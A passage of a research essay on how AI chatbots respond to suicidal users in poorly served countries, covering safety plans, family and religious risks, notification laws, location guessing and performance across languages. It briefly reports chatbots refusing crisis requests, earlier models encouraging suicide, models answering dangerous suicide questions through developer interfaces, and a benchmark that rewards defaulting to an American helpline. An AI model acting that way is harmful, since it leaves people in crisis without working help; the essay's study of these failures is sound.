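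Evidence for safety plans is encouraging but comes from a very different setting. Barbara Stanley and colleagues studied 1,640 patients at American veterans' hospitals in 2018. Of those who made a plan with a clinician and then received follow-up calls, 3% showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, compared with 5% at hospitals that offered usual care. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the calls may have helped more than the plan.

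The model should also keep talking with him. It can ask him to write again after he has moved the pesticides, and again when he wakes up. If he does, it should remember the plan and ask how the night went. If he doesn't, a chatbot that can't message him first can't find out why.

### Doing more without becoming the service

A sensible neighbour with some training could do all of this, which is the main argument for letting a model do it. In Montreal, a chatbot that only gives a referral leaves the work to people who do it better, but the farmer has no such people to hand. He is choosing between the model and an unanswered phone, so the model should be judged against that, even if it would look inadequate beside a good therapist. Saltz and Leibowicz note that millions of people already rely on chatbots as their main or only mental health support. If chatbots withheld safety plans, these people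 would keep using them and get less useful help.

The opposing worry is that an untested system gradually replaces health services. A man who feels better after a night of messages may decide not to walk to the clinic. A health minister with four cents a person to spend may decide that a free app can replace a nurse. The poorest people would then end up with software in place of care, and they would have had the least say in it. The company could also change the model or withdraw it from the country without asking anyone there.

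Saltz and Leibowicz point to research in which chatbots underestimated users' suicide risk. In Montreal, a crisis worker might catch such a mistake an hour later. Nobody would catch it in the farmer's case, so an error that is tolerable in a well-served city could be fatal where the model is the only help available. Scarcity is therefore a reason for the model to do more, but also to demand better proof that it works.

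Which tasks the model should take on depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A clumsy safety plan or a wasted trip to a neighbour's house does little harm, but telling a man that he seems to be at low risk, or that he can stop his medicine, could kill him. The model can therefore help with the practical steps in every country, and leave diagnosis, treatment and risk assessment to people who can examine him. It should also use each conversation to help him reach someone, even if that is a nurse he can't see for two days.

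The worry about ministers has to be addressed outside the chat, because a model's wording can't determine a health budget. A provider could help fund the crisis lines it refers people to, and tell health ministries where users most often report that nobody answered. It should also refuse to let a government describe its general chatbot as a crisis service.

### What to find out

The easiest missing evidence to gather is how often someone answers each helpline. The provider could collect it through the test calls that keep a helpline directory up to date, if it kept them short and avoided the busiest times so that they didn't block a real caller. It could then replace the guesses in the table above with measured rates and stop recommending a line at hours when nobody ever answers.

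A trial should test whether the extra help does any good. In places without a reliable crisis line, half the users with suicidal thoughts could receive a sympathetic reply and a referral. The other half could also receive the safety plan, the conversation about pesticides and a message the next day. Local clinicians would have to supervise the trial and be able to step in. The most informative result would be how many people in each group had spoken to a health worker or another trusted person within a month. If the extra help lowered that number, the fear that chatbots displace care would be justified and providers should cut back on it. If it raised the number and suicidal thoughts eased, the case for offering it widely would be strong.

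Deaths would be the best measure but the hardest to use. If one in a thousand participants would otherwise die by suicide during the trial, researchers would need about 94,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a treatment that halved the risk. A large provider could recruit that many, but it would then have to learn who had died. *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries* reports that 78 of 140 such countries have no system for registering deaths.

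Malawi recorded 366 suicides in 2023, fewer than two per 100,000 people, but Lifeline Malawi's deputy director put the rate in three districts at 11.6. Seed Global Health reports that deaths rose from 126 in the first quarter of 2024 to 153 in the first quarter of 2025, which could mean more suicides or better records. Until a country like Malawi can count suicides reliably, a trial there would have to measure whether people reached care and whether they harmed themselves again.

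## When family and religion protect and when they endanger

Where clinics are scarce, relatives, friends and religious leaders provide most of the help a suicidal person can get. Even in a city with more clinics, such as Montreal, a model that encourages users to talk to somebody will often suggest one of these people. This is the best advice for many users but dangerous for others, who may live on the same street.

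### Whom suicidal people turn to

In the WHO World Mental Health Surveys, interviewers visited homes in 21 countries and asked adults about suicidal thoughts and any help they had received. *Treatment of suicidal people around the world* (Bruffaerts, Demyttenaere and colleagues, 2018) found that 39% of people who had been suicidal in the past year had received some treatment for emotional problems. The share was 56% in high-income countries, 28% in middle-income countries and 17% in low-income countries. The data are old (the paper first appeared in 2011 and counts China as a low-income country), and neither Pakistan nor Malawi took part.

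Of the suicidal people who had no treatment, 58% thought they hadn't needed it, 27% wanted to handle the problem alone, 12% mentioned money and 7% mentioned stigma. Pitman and Osborn (2011), in *Cross-cultural attitudes to help-seeking amongst suicidal persons*, concluded that attitudes to treatment are a bigger barrier than stigma or cost. But the 7% is probably too low, because interviewers didn't ask about stigma if someone had already said they needed no help. Among the people they did ask, about 16% mentioned it. People who are ashamed may also find it easier to say they didn't need help.

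Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, in *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, pooled 94 studies and found that 46% of suicidal people had told someone, more often a relative than a friend or professional. In *Non-fatal suicidal behaviour in rural Ethiopia*, 60% had told nobody about their suicidal thoughts or acts, and the rest had most often told their families. In *Suicide risk communication and intervention preferences for veterans and service members*, 62% of 31,180 Americans said they would trust family with such thoughts, 26% a crisis line and 23% a chaplain.

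People turn to religious leaders for help more in some countries than in others. In the WHO surveys, about 12% of adults who had used any service for their mental health had gone to a religious adviser, but in some poorer countries up to 30% had. Most people with severe disorders who saw a religious adviser were also getting other care. In Nigeria, though, about 42% of them were not, so a pastor or imam may have been their only helper outside their own circle. In *Mental health literacy and help-seeking behaviour among Egyptian undergraduates*, students said they were slightly more likely to take suicidal thoughts to a religious leader than to their parents, and less likely to call a helpline than to go to either. They said they were most likely to go to a mental health professional, but students' answers to a survey are a poor guide to what they do in a crisis.

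There is better evidence for adolescents. *Social support and mental health among adolescents in Kenya, Indonesia, and Vietnam* (Maravilla, Fine and colleagues, 2025) uses national surveys to sort almost 17,000 young people aged 10 to 17 into three groups. The largest relied mainly on a parent or other caregiver. Another got on well with the caregiver but took their worries to other people. The smallest had a weak relationship with the caregiver and limited support elsewhere, although a third to a half of them talked to friends.

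| Country | Adolescents with limited support | Suicidal thoughts in the past year, limited support | Suicidal thoughts in the past year, caregiver support | Limited-support group as a share of all adolescents with suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 12% | 15.3% | 2.5% | 39% |
| Indonesia | 14% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 47% |
| Vietnam | 9% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 21% |

The last column comes from multiplying each group's size by its rate of suicidal thoughts. The estimates are rough because few adolescents in Indonesia and Vietnam reported such thoughts, but they show why a rule that makes sense for adolescents in general can be a bad one for responding to self-harm. Most young Kenyans can talk to the adult who looks after them, yet about two in five of those with suicidal thoughts belong to the group that mostly can't.

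The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show that poor support caused the suicidal thoughts. Depression can make a child withdraw from good parents or believe those parents don't care. Few of these young people had a professional to turn to instead. Wahdi, Astrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health service use among adolescents in three low- and middle-income countries*, found that only 12% of Kenyan adolescents with a mental disorder had used any support service in the past year, even counting faith leaders. The figure was 8% in Vietnam and 5% in Indonesia. Caregivers answered that question, so these figures wouldn't include visits a child had kept secret.

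### Involving the family after self-harm

Trials of family involvement have had mixed results. In 2018 David Cottrell and colleagues published a trial of 832 English adolescents who had harmed themselves at least twice. Half received family therapy and half usual care. Over the next 18 months, 28% of the family therapy group and 25% of the usual care group went to hospital after harming themselves again. Family therapy was no better than usual care, but parents can take part in usual care too, so the trial doesn't show what happens when a family doesn't know about the self-harm.

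Cheryl King and colleagues enrolled 448 American adolescents who were in psychiatric hospitals because of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Half of them chose several adults to support them, from inside or outside the family, with their parents' approval. Staff explained the young person's treatment to these adults and phoned them every week for three months. The programme made little difference to suicidal thoughts or attempts in the first year. But 11 to 14 years later, two of the 223 people in that group had died of any cause, compared with 13 of the 225 who had received only usual care.

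The programme's early effects were so weak that it is hard to explain how it could have prevented so many later deaths, and 15 deaths are too few to rule out luck. Still, this is the closest evidence there is on whether involving people chosen by the patient helps. The adults in the trial had training and a professional to call, but a friend or relative alerted by a chatbot's provider usually won't have either.

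### When a relative is the danger

Violence at home makes suicide more likely and makes it less safe to tell anyone there about suicidal thoughts. In WHO interviews with about 24,000 women in ten countries, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Tanzania, women whose partners had ever been violent towards them had nearly four times the odds of having attempted suicide (Ellsberg et al., 2008). Among young people in Nairobi who had suicidal thoughts, 17% blamed family stress or violence, according to *Toward integrating clinical and non-clinical associates of suicidality*.

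There is less evidence on forced marriage. In 2013 Anastasia Gage published a survey of 2,172 girls aged 10 to 17 in the Amhara region of Ethiopia. Girls who were married or promised in marriage, or whose families had received a marriage request, were about twice as likely as other girls to have had recent suicidal thoughts. In its guidance on forced marriage, the British government tells professionals not to approach the family of someone at risk and not to use relatives as interpreters. It also warns that they may get only one chance to speak to the person. A chatbot that suggested someone at risk talk things over with their parents would go against this guidance.

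So-called honour violence, in which relatives attack someone they believe has shamed them, is another danger. After visiting south-eastern Turkey in 2006, Yakın Ertürk, then the UN's special rapporteur on violence against women, concluded that some recorded suicides of women there were probably killings that relatives had disguised, or deaths they had forced. Nobody knows how common this is. But if relatives like these receive a message that a woman has talked about suicide, they could use it to explain her death after killing her or forcing her to kill herself.

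For gay and transgender people, the danger is often rejection. In 2009 Caitlin Ryan and colleagues surveyed 224 lesbian, gay and bisexual young adults in California. Those whose families had rejected them most strongly in adolescence were about eight times as likely to have attempted suicide as those who had met little or no rejection. The sample was small and local, and participants were recalling events from years before. One person who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues about using a chatbot in a crisis was distressed about being LGBTQ, lived in what they called a homophobic area, and hadn't come out to family or friends. For someone in that position, asking a parent for help may mean coming out to them.

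People who confide in a chatbot may also be more likely than others to have trouble at home. *The Relationship Between Family Dynamics and Help-Seeking and Disclosure of Adolescent Self-Harm* (Hammond, Gravel and colleagues, 2025) studied 359 adolescents in Ontario who had thought about suicide or harmed themselves. Suicidal adolescents with harsher or more inconsistent parents were more likely to have looked for help online. In families that got on badly, adolescents who told anyone were less likely to tell a relative than someone outside the family. Only 15% of the suicidal adolescents, and 9% of the girls among them, had told a parent or other relative.

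That survey dates from 2014, before ChatGPT existed, but newer accounts fit it. In 40% of the crises that people described to Ajmani and colleagues, the trigger was a relationship, often with someone they would normally have turned to for help. One person's only support was a boyfriend, who was also the problem.

### Religion and suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths

Religious people are less likely to die by suicide than other people, but only slightly less likely to think about it. *Relationship of Religion with Suicidal Ideation, Suicide Plan, Suicide Attempt* (Poorolajal, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2021) combined 63 studies with about eight million participants. Believers had 17% lower odds of suicidal thoughts than non-believers, 16% lower odds of an attempt and 69% lower odds of dying by suicide. The two groups showed no clear difference in suicide plans.

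The reduction in deaths is large but uncertain. The estimate comes from only eight results, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 86%. Faith may stop people from acting on suicidal thoughts without making those thoughts less common. Religious families and officials may be more reluctant to call a death a suicide. And people who are well enough to attend services may have been at lower risk to begin with. Results varied widely between studies, and Poorolajal and colleagues couldn't explain the differences by region, sex or type of study. Few studies came from Africa or from Muslim-majority countries.

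The benefit looks smaller among people who are already ill. Van den Brink and colleagues (2024), in *Religiosity, Spirituality, Meaning-Making, and Suicidality in Psychiatric Patients and Suicide Attempters*, found a small protective link overall, but patients with religious struggles, such as feeling that God had abandoned or was punishing them, were more suicidal. Van den Brink and colleagues point out that these struggles can be a cause of suicidal thoughts or a symptom of the illness behind them. A nine-year study of patients, *Religiousness, depressive problems and suicidal ideation*, found that belonging to a religion made suicidal thoughts neither more nor less likely.

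The same faith can protect against suicide or raise the risk of it, sometimes in the same person. *The Role of Spirituality and Religiosity*, a review of research on people with psychosis, reports that some said their religion's condemnation of suicide had helped keep them alive, while others had attempted suicide after losing their religious community or because they longed to be with God.

Condemnation can also keep people from asking for help. An article in The Conversation lists shame and fear of rejection among the main reasons people hide suicidal thoughts. *The role of spirituality and religion when nurses care for people*, a review of eight studies, suggests this fear is sometimes justified, because some nurses struggled to care for suicidal patients due to their own religious beliefs. A man in Lahore who read in May 2026 that the Federal Shariat Court had called suicide a cardinal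 sin may well expect the same condemnation from a doctor or an imam.

### Speaking with a believer

Suppose this man tells a model that he has prayed for months, still wants to die, and thinks God has turned away from him. The model could make the mistake of preaching to him that suicide is a sin, a belief he is already punishing himself with. It could also wrongly treat his faith as the problem, for example by saying religion has taught him to feel guilty. Muslims in *Mental‐Health Help‐Seeking Among Muslims in the Liverpool City Region* described faith and medicine as working together, and the study warns that clinicians who assume a religious explanation is irrational may put people off care.

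A better reply would stay close to his words. The model could say that it sounds lonely to keep praying and feel no answer, and ask whether he is thinking of ending his life. Once it knows whether he is safe for now, it could ask, "Has your faith been a comfort through this, or has it made things heavier, or both?" If he says prayer is the one thing that gets him through the night, it belongs in his safety plan. If he says he only feels accused, the model shouldn't tell him to pray more.

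He may ask whether God will punish him for his thoughts. The model has no authority to give a religious ruling, but it can tell him that many Muslim scholars teach that God doesn't hold people to account for thoughts they don't act on, and that he could ask a scholar he trusts. He may also wonder whether seeing a doctor shows a lack of faith. *Headaches, mental health disorders, and religiosity*, a Saudi study, notes that Islamic tradition encourages people both to rely on God and to seek professional help. The model can share this, but should present it as something many Muslims believe and let him decide whether it fits.

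A model probably shouldn't be the first to mention the religious prohibition on suicide to a suicidal believer. Mentioning it might help keep him alive if the prohibition is part of what protects believers, but he already knows it, and hearing it from the model would probably add to his shame and might make him stop writing. If he says that the prohibition is what stops him, the model can take that seriously and ask what else stops him.

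An imam might help the man more than a chatbot can, or might condemn him. The Liverpool participants trusted their faith leaders, but not all of those leaders knew how to respond safely. Before revealing anything, the man could ask the imam how he would advise someone who had such thoughts. A kind answer would make it easier for the man to talk about his own, and it would do him little harm if the answer was harsh.

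### Three rules for bringing in the family

A provider could have its model suggest turning to family by default, do so only if the user suggests it first, or ask who is safe before suggesting anyone. The case of two 19-year-old students in Lahore illustrates how these rules differ. Late one night, each of them writes, "I want to die. I can't face my family tomorrow."

The first has failed her exams. Her father borrowed money for the fees, and she believes he would be better off without her. He is a gentle man and would be horrified to know she thinks this. The second has a boyfriend, and her brother has found his messages. Her parents have brought forward her wedding to a cousin she has refused to marry, and her brother says he will kill her if she disgraces the family.

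If the model suggests family by default, the first student may wake her father, who may sit up with her until morning. The second student would see at once that the model doesn't understand her situation. She might close the app, or she might be desperate enough to take the advice, which could get her killed.

If the model never mentions family unprompted, the second student is safer, but the first stays alone because she is mistaken about her father and has ruled out the person who would most want to help. In countries with few other sources of support, the rule would also keep the model from bringing up the most common one.

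Asking first works better for both students, but one question isn't enough. If the model asks each student whether there is anyone she would feel safe telling, both might answer "Nobody," even though only one of them is afraid of violence. The model needs to follow up with a question like "What do you think would happen if your father knew?" The first student writes that he would cry, because he has given up so much for her. The second writes that her brother would find out and kill her.

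The model can tell the first student that a father who would cry might also want to know, and offer to help her work out how to start telling him. It shouldn't press her if she still says no. With the second student, it should drop the subject of her parents and ask whether she is in danger tonight and whether anyone else reads her phone. She needs help with the threat as well as her suicidal thoughts, so the local settings should include services for women escaping violence. If she mentions an aunt, the model should ask whether the aunt would keep this from her brother.

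Experts whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed suggested gentler ways to begin. The model could say, "Let's name people in your life and see who may be supportive," or ask whether the user has a person or place to go to tomorrow. Listing names lets the user leave out a brother without explaining why.

This rule depends on the user's judgement, which can be wrong. A frightened woman may trust a cousin who tells everyone, and a depressed one may misjudge a loving mother. Questions also take time, which matters if the user has already harmed herself. In that case, the model should tell the first student to wake her father and call an ambulance, and it should give the second the ambulance number and suggest going to a neighbour. Where nobody's life is at risk within the hour, one or two extra questions are worth the delay to avoid the worst mistake.

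### Notification that the user chose or the law imposed

The stakes are higher with notification, because the provider contacts somebody instead of leaving that to the user. The user may have chosen this, as with ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, or the law may require it, as in China. Suppose Pakistan copied the Chinese rule, and the two students had each entered their father's number because the registration form had a field for one.

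The law might serve the first student better than the voluntary feature would, because her father gets a call at midnight and goes to her room. Under the voluntary feature, she may never have named anyone, since it had not occurred to her that she would need to, in which case he would have slept through the night.

The call could be disastrous for the second. Her father learns that she is suicidal and has been confiding in something outside the family, and he tells her brother. The voluntary feature would have let her name a teacher or a friend's mother instead. If she had named nobody, her family would at least not have been told.

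A law that protects the first student puts the second at some risk, and no legislature knows how many users are like each. The Kenyan and Indonesian figures suggest that young people with weak support at home are a large minority of those with suicidal thoughts, although weak support is much more common than danger at home. King's trial is a reason to let users choose the adults, and perhaps to give those adults some training.

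Lawmakers who want compulsory notification could make it safer. They could let users list people whom the provider must never contact, and require a trained person to read recent messages for signs of violence before anyone calls. If the second student had written about her brother's threat, that reviewer would know not to call her home. Children need the same exception, because a parent who is forcing a daughter to marry is also her legal guardian.

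### How to find out which rule is safest

A provider could run a trial comparing the rule that the model never raises family with the rule that it asks who is safe. Assigning anyone to the default of suggesting family would be wrong, given what is already known about violence at home. A month later, researchers would ask users whether they had told anyone, how that person reacted, and whether telling led to violence, confinement, eviction or the loss of their phone. Users would have to choose how the researchers contacted them, because a relative might see the message.

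Serious harm may be rare, so the trial would need to be large. If 3,000 people told someone after the model asked who was safe to tell, and none came to serious harm, researchers could be fairly confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. A provider with more than a million at-risk users each week could find that many people. A smaller comparison among religious users could test whether asking about faith keeps them in the conversation and makes them more willing to accept help.

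Chinese regulators could supply the missing evidence on compulsory notification by requiring providers to record whom they reached and to check on the user privately a month later. If nearly all users said the call had helped, privacy would be a weaker reason to oppose such laws elsewhere. If even one in 50 had suffered violence because of it, a duty without exceptions would be very hard to defend.

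## Whether the system knows where the user is and responds as well in every language

A provider can't apply China's notification rule, explain Pakistan's law on suicide attempts or give the number for Lifeline Malawi unless it knows which country the user is in, and usually it has to guess. Even when the provider guesses correctly, the model has to recognise a crisis in whatever language the user writes.

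### How a product guesses the country

Many products first estimate a user's country from their network address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Websites receive this number automatically, and commercial databases match blocks of numbers to countries. But the address shows where the connection joins the internet, which may not be where the person is. A Canadian who visits Malawi and keeps her own SIM card may appear to be in Canada, because phone companies often send a travelling customer's data through the home network.

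A virtual private network (VPN) has the same effect because it sends traffic through a server in another country. People use VPNs to reach blocked sites, and some to hide from a government or a violent partner. Someone who uses ChatGPT in Shanghai, where OpenAI doesn't offer it, probably appears to be elsewhere. The address is therefore likely to indicate the wrong country for some of the people whom a wrong response could hurt most.

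The country on a user's account may come from a registration form, a phone number or a payment card. It doesn't change when the user travels or turns on a VPN, but it also doesn't change when they emigrate, so a student from Lahore who moves to Los Angeles may keep a Pakistani account for years. Many chatbots also work without an account.

Language is a poor guide to location. Spanish is the main language of about 20 countries, and people in Montreal, Lahore and Malawi all write to chatbots in English. A message in Punjabi suggests that the user might prefer a counsellor who speaks Punjabi, but if she lives in Montreal she still needs a Canadian crisis line.

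What users write, when it is clear, is the best evidence of which country's helpline to give, but it is often unclear. Hyderabad, for example, is a city in both India and Pakistan. A man in Montreal might be writing about his suicidal brother in Lahore, in which case a Pakistani helpline number would be useful, but his network address would indicate Canada.

When an app is built on another company's model, the model's provider may not even see the user's network address. The app's server passes the message on, so the provider sees the server's address, which may be in Virginia. Unless the developer also passes on the user's country, the model can infer it only from the text.

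### Tests of crisis numbers

In 2025 Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues in Poland published a test of 29 chatbots, of which 24 were mental health apps and five were general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, the researchers sent increasingly alarming messages based on a standard questionnaire for assessing suicide risk. They then checked whether each chatbot gave the correct emergency number, recommended a specialist and was clear about its own limits.

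The researchers rated 15 chatbots marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Of the 23 that advised emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that many apps listed American numbers when they had no location. But even after the researchers named a country, only slightly more than half gave the right local number, so better location detection wouldn't have helped the rest.

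OpenAI and Google have replaced the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini since then. Small apps may change more slowly. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, a 2026 assessment of commercial AI apps, rated none of them good and gave them an average score of 24.9 out of 65.

*Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, Hart's article for the technology site The Verge, describes a simpler test. In December 2025, Hart was in London when he told a range of chatbots that he was having thoughts of hurting himself and asked each for a crisis line.

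| Product | First reply | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini | Correct British services | No correction needed |
| Claude, DeepSeek, Character.AI | American crisis lines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a question about location | Suitable services once he said he was in the UK |
| Grok | Refusal, with a pointer to IASP | A useful answer once he gave his location |
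| Meta AI | Refusal | Services in Florida after he reworded the request; local ones after Meta fixed a fault |
| Replika | A cheerful remark that ignored what he had said | British services when he repeated the request |
| Ash | The American 988 line | The same reply on a retest, plus a pop-up with British services |
| Earkick, Therachat | American numbers only | No correction reported |

Meta AI and Claude could both identify Hart's location when he asked, yet Meta AI gave him services in Florida and Claude pointed him to American crisis lines. Their makers evidently had his location but weren't using it in the crisis reply. According to their own replies, Grok and DeepSeek had no access to his location, so they could have learned it only by asking him.

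Hart also tried a VPN, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave suitable crisis line numbers for whichever country he selected. A woman in Lahore who connects through London would therefore get a British number.

A single reporter's test of one message in one city can't establish an error rate, and some of the faults are probably gone. Anthropic, for example, described its location-based banner the same month. Other findings from 2025 are also becoming outdated. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found the leading models far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, though a model that has improved in this way can still give the wrong phone number.

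People also send these messages to products that weren't designed for crises. When Futurism reporters posed as a suicidal customer, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus often offered a hotline, but the number was frequently wrong.

### Models that receive no location

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026), an audit in JMIR Mental Health, tested five models on 2,046 messages from public datasets. The models received no instructions, earlier conversation or location, roughly as they would in an app whose developer had added nothing. An automated judge, which the researchers had checked against human experts, scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

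OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and DeepSeek's v3.2-exp very rarely gave harmful replies. OpenAI's older gpt-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and xAI's Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. All five relied on formulaic replies that often didn't fit the user's circumstances. If a message didn't mention a country, a model could find out where the user was only by asking.

OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI have all released newer models since. But anyone can download Llama 4 Scout or the DeepSeek model and keep using it, so other developers' apps may still run versions that the original makers have replaced.

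Apps built on a model may lack other protections as well. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put the same 30 questions about suicide to five models, 100 times through the public website and 100 times through the interface that developers use. The models were GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout, at least three of which already have successors.

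Clinicians had ranked the questions by how dangerous a direct answer would be. Models directly answered the most dangerous ones 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the developer interface. The researchers sent no instructions through that interface, so a careful developer who adds them should get a lower rate. But an app from a careless developer could both give a user in Malawi an American helpline and answer dangerous questions more often than the websites do.

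Even with American users and American services, referrals are often incomplete. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article from October 2026, reported on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but bad at directing people to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, measured the same pattern. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 English conversations and, for each one, a weighted checklist of what a good reply should contain. Three AI judges then marked replies from 25 models made by ten developers. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted requirements, the median model met 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick met 41.2%.

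In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one referral step that the clinicians wanted. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The missing step was often something more specific.

The benchmark could encourage the mistake that Hart found in London. Its checklists are based on American crisis services, so a model can earn credit for giving 988 when the user's location is unknown, and it might lose marks for asking for the country first. This gives developers who want a high score a reason to make 988 the default.

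### What a 5% error costs

If a product identifies the right country for 95% of users at risk, the other 5% get another country's local settings. At that error rate, this would affect 90,000 of the estimated 1.8 million ChatGPT users at risk each week.

If 30% of the 5,000 were willing to call a crisis line, 1,500 would dial a number that doesn't connect or that reaches a service in another country. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford, told Hart that people in acute distress may then give up, or take the failure as confirmation that their situation is hopeless. Others will write back, and the model can correct itself in its next message.

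Poor directories probably cause more wrong numbers than errors in detecting the user's country. In Pichowicz's study, slightly more than half of the chatbots gave the right number once they knew the country. If that share is 55%, a product that detects the country 95% of the time gives the right number to only 52% of users. Perfect detection would raise this to 55%. Keeping detection at 95% and using a directory that is right 95% of the time would raise it to 90%. A provider with a poor directory should fix the directory before buying better location data.

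A wrong legal notification is a different kind of mistake because it can't be undone. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 users live in a country whose law requires providers to alert a relative, and the other 90,000 live in countries without such a law. If the product identifies the user's country correctly 95% of the time, it breaks the law by failing to alert the relatives of 500 people in the first group. It also places 4,500 of the others in the wrong country. If a fifth of those errors point to the country with the notification law, the product alerts the relatives of 900 people under a law that doesn't apply to them.

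The alert will bring help to some of the 900, but it could lead to violence against a woman who is using a VPN to hide from her family, and the provider could not undo that harm. VPN users also tend to appear to be in the few countries where VPN companies keep their servers, so the number could be much higher than 900 if one of those countries passed a notification law.

Wrong information about the law can do harm too, although the model can correct it if the user is still in the conversation. A user in Lahore who appears to be in London might be told that attempting suicide isn't a crime, and be unprepared for the police. A user in London who is told that it is a crime might avoid hospital for fear of an offence that no longer exists there.

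A guess about the user's country that is right 95% of the time is therefore good enough for choosing which helpline to show first, provided the user can correct it, but not for contacting a relative. A model that explains the law should name the country it means, so the user can see when the guess is wrong.

### Asking the user

Experts told Hart that chatbots should have asked where he was before giving any helpline number. Users who want a working helpline have good reason to answer honestly, and asking works for travellers, migrants and VPN users. Adding the question also costs the developer of a small app almost nothing.

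But asking users where they are delays help, and chatbots are already slow to offer it. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers and found that chatbots often took several exchanges to refer a user to a crisis service or professional. Some people will also stop writing when asked, especially if they fear someone is tracing them.

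If 80% of the same 100,000 users answered the question correctly and the product guessed for the rest, the number of people with wrong settings would fall from 5,000 to 1,000. The question would spare 4,000 people a wrong number, but it would do more harm than good if it drove away more than 4,000 users, or 4% of the total. This assumes that a lost user is as badly off as one with a wrong number.

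A provider can avoid most of this trade-off by having the model guess the user's country and ask about it in the same message. The model could write, "If you're in the UK, you can call Samaritans on 116 123 at any time. If you're somewhere else, tell me which country and I'll find a number there." Users don't have to answer before getting help, and a user in Lahore can see that the number isn't for her. The model should ask only for the country, or for the province or district if services differ within the country, and never for an address. If it can't guess the country, it can ask and include a link to an international directory.

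Asking users where they are works less well for notification, because some have a reason to lie. A woman in Shanghai who doesn't want her family to know could say she is in Canada, and a Chinese regulator is unlikely to accept her word as the provider's defence. The provider would have to rely on what she gave at registration and check it against her network address and messages. If the account is Chinese but she writes about her landlord in Toronto, a trained person should review the case before anyone calls her parents.

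### Responses in other languages

A Pakistani helpline number is no use if the model doesn't realise that a message in Punjabi is about suicide. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, on the same material in English and Chinese. The models first answered questionnaires that psychologists use to measure stigma, which ask, for example, how far someone agrees that seeing a therapist would make them feel inferior. On the questionnaire about the shame of seeking help, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English on a five-point scale. Most of the other questionnaires also produced higher stigma scores in Chinese, although one showed no difference for Qwen3.

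Xu and Hu also gave the models practical tasks, because a questionnaire score doesn't show how a model would treat a frightened user. Qwen3 recognised 55% of stigmatising conversations in English but only 44% of the same conversations in Chinese, while GPT-4o recognised 47% in English and 43% in Chinese. When the models judged how depressed the writers of social media posts were, both were more likely to underestimate severity in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated severity only in the Chinese version of 43 posts, and only in the English version of 11.

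An underrated message could fail to set off a crisis response. But GPT-4o overrated severity more often in English, which would cause more false alarms. The Chinese posts were translations from English, so the results can't measure how well the models understand the ways Chinese speakers describe distress. Both models are old now, and neither task involved answering someone who was suicidal.

Chinese is among the languages with the most training text, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the gap. The models may have learned different attitudes from Chinese writing. A Chichewa speaker could face both problems: too little training text, and attitudes the model learned from the text that exists.

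*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect depression or suicidal thoughts in posts originally written in six languages. It also translated the posts into English and back to see how much translation would hide. The table gives results for the four of its eight datasets that cover suicidal thoughts. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a high score means the model found most of the real cases and raised few false alarms.

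| Language | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, translated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translated | Ministral 8B, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Thai | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Arabic | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Spanish | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

Scores in the table can be safely compared only within a row, because the posts in different languages came from different collections, with different sizes and labelling methods. The table therefore doesn't show that models understand suicidal people better in Thai than in Spanish. In every row, translation lowered the two larger models' scores by 0.06 to 0.10. A provider that translates every message into English before checking it for risk would translate only once, so its scores might fall less, but it would probably still miss some people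 whom a check in the original language would catch.

Ministral 8B, a small model that is cheap to run, did far worse than the other two. All three are out of date, and the larger models scored higher when asked to reason step by step, so current models may do considerably better. The gap between large and small models still matters, because a developer serving people with little money has a reason to choose a small, cheap model.

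In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) looked at where AI products send people who ask about mental health. In June and July 2026, they put three questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview in seven languages. One question asked what crisis resources exist for suicidal thoughts, and the other two were about diagnosing depression and finding trustworthy information. The results combine all three questions.

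Answers in English cited 12.3 sources on average, compared with 11.2 in Spanish and 7.1 in Twi, a language of Ghana. The gap between languages varied by product. ChatGPT gave no sources in a third of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones, whereas Perplexity cited roughly the same number in every language.

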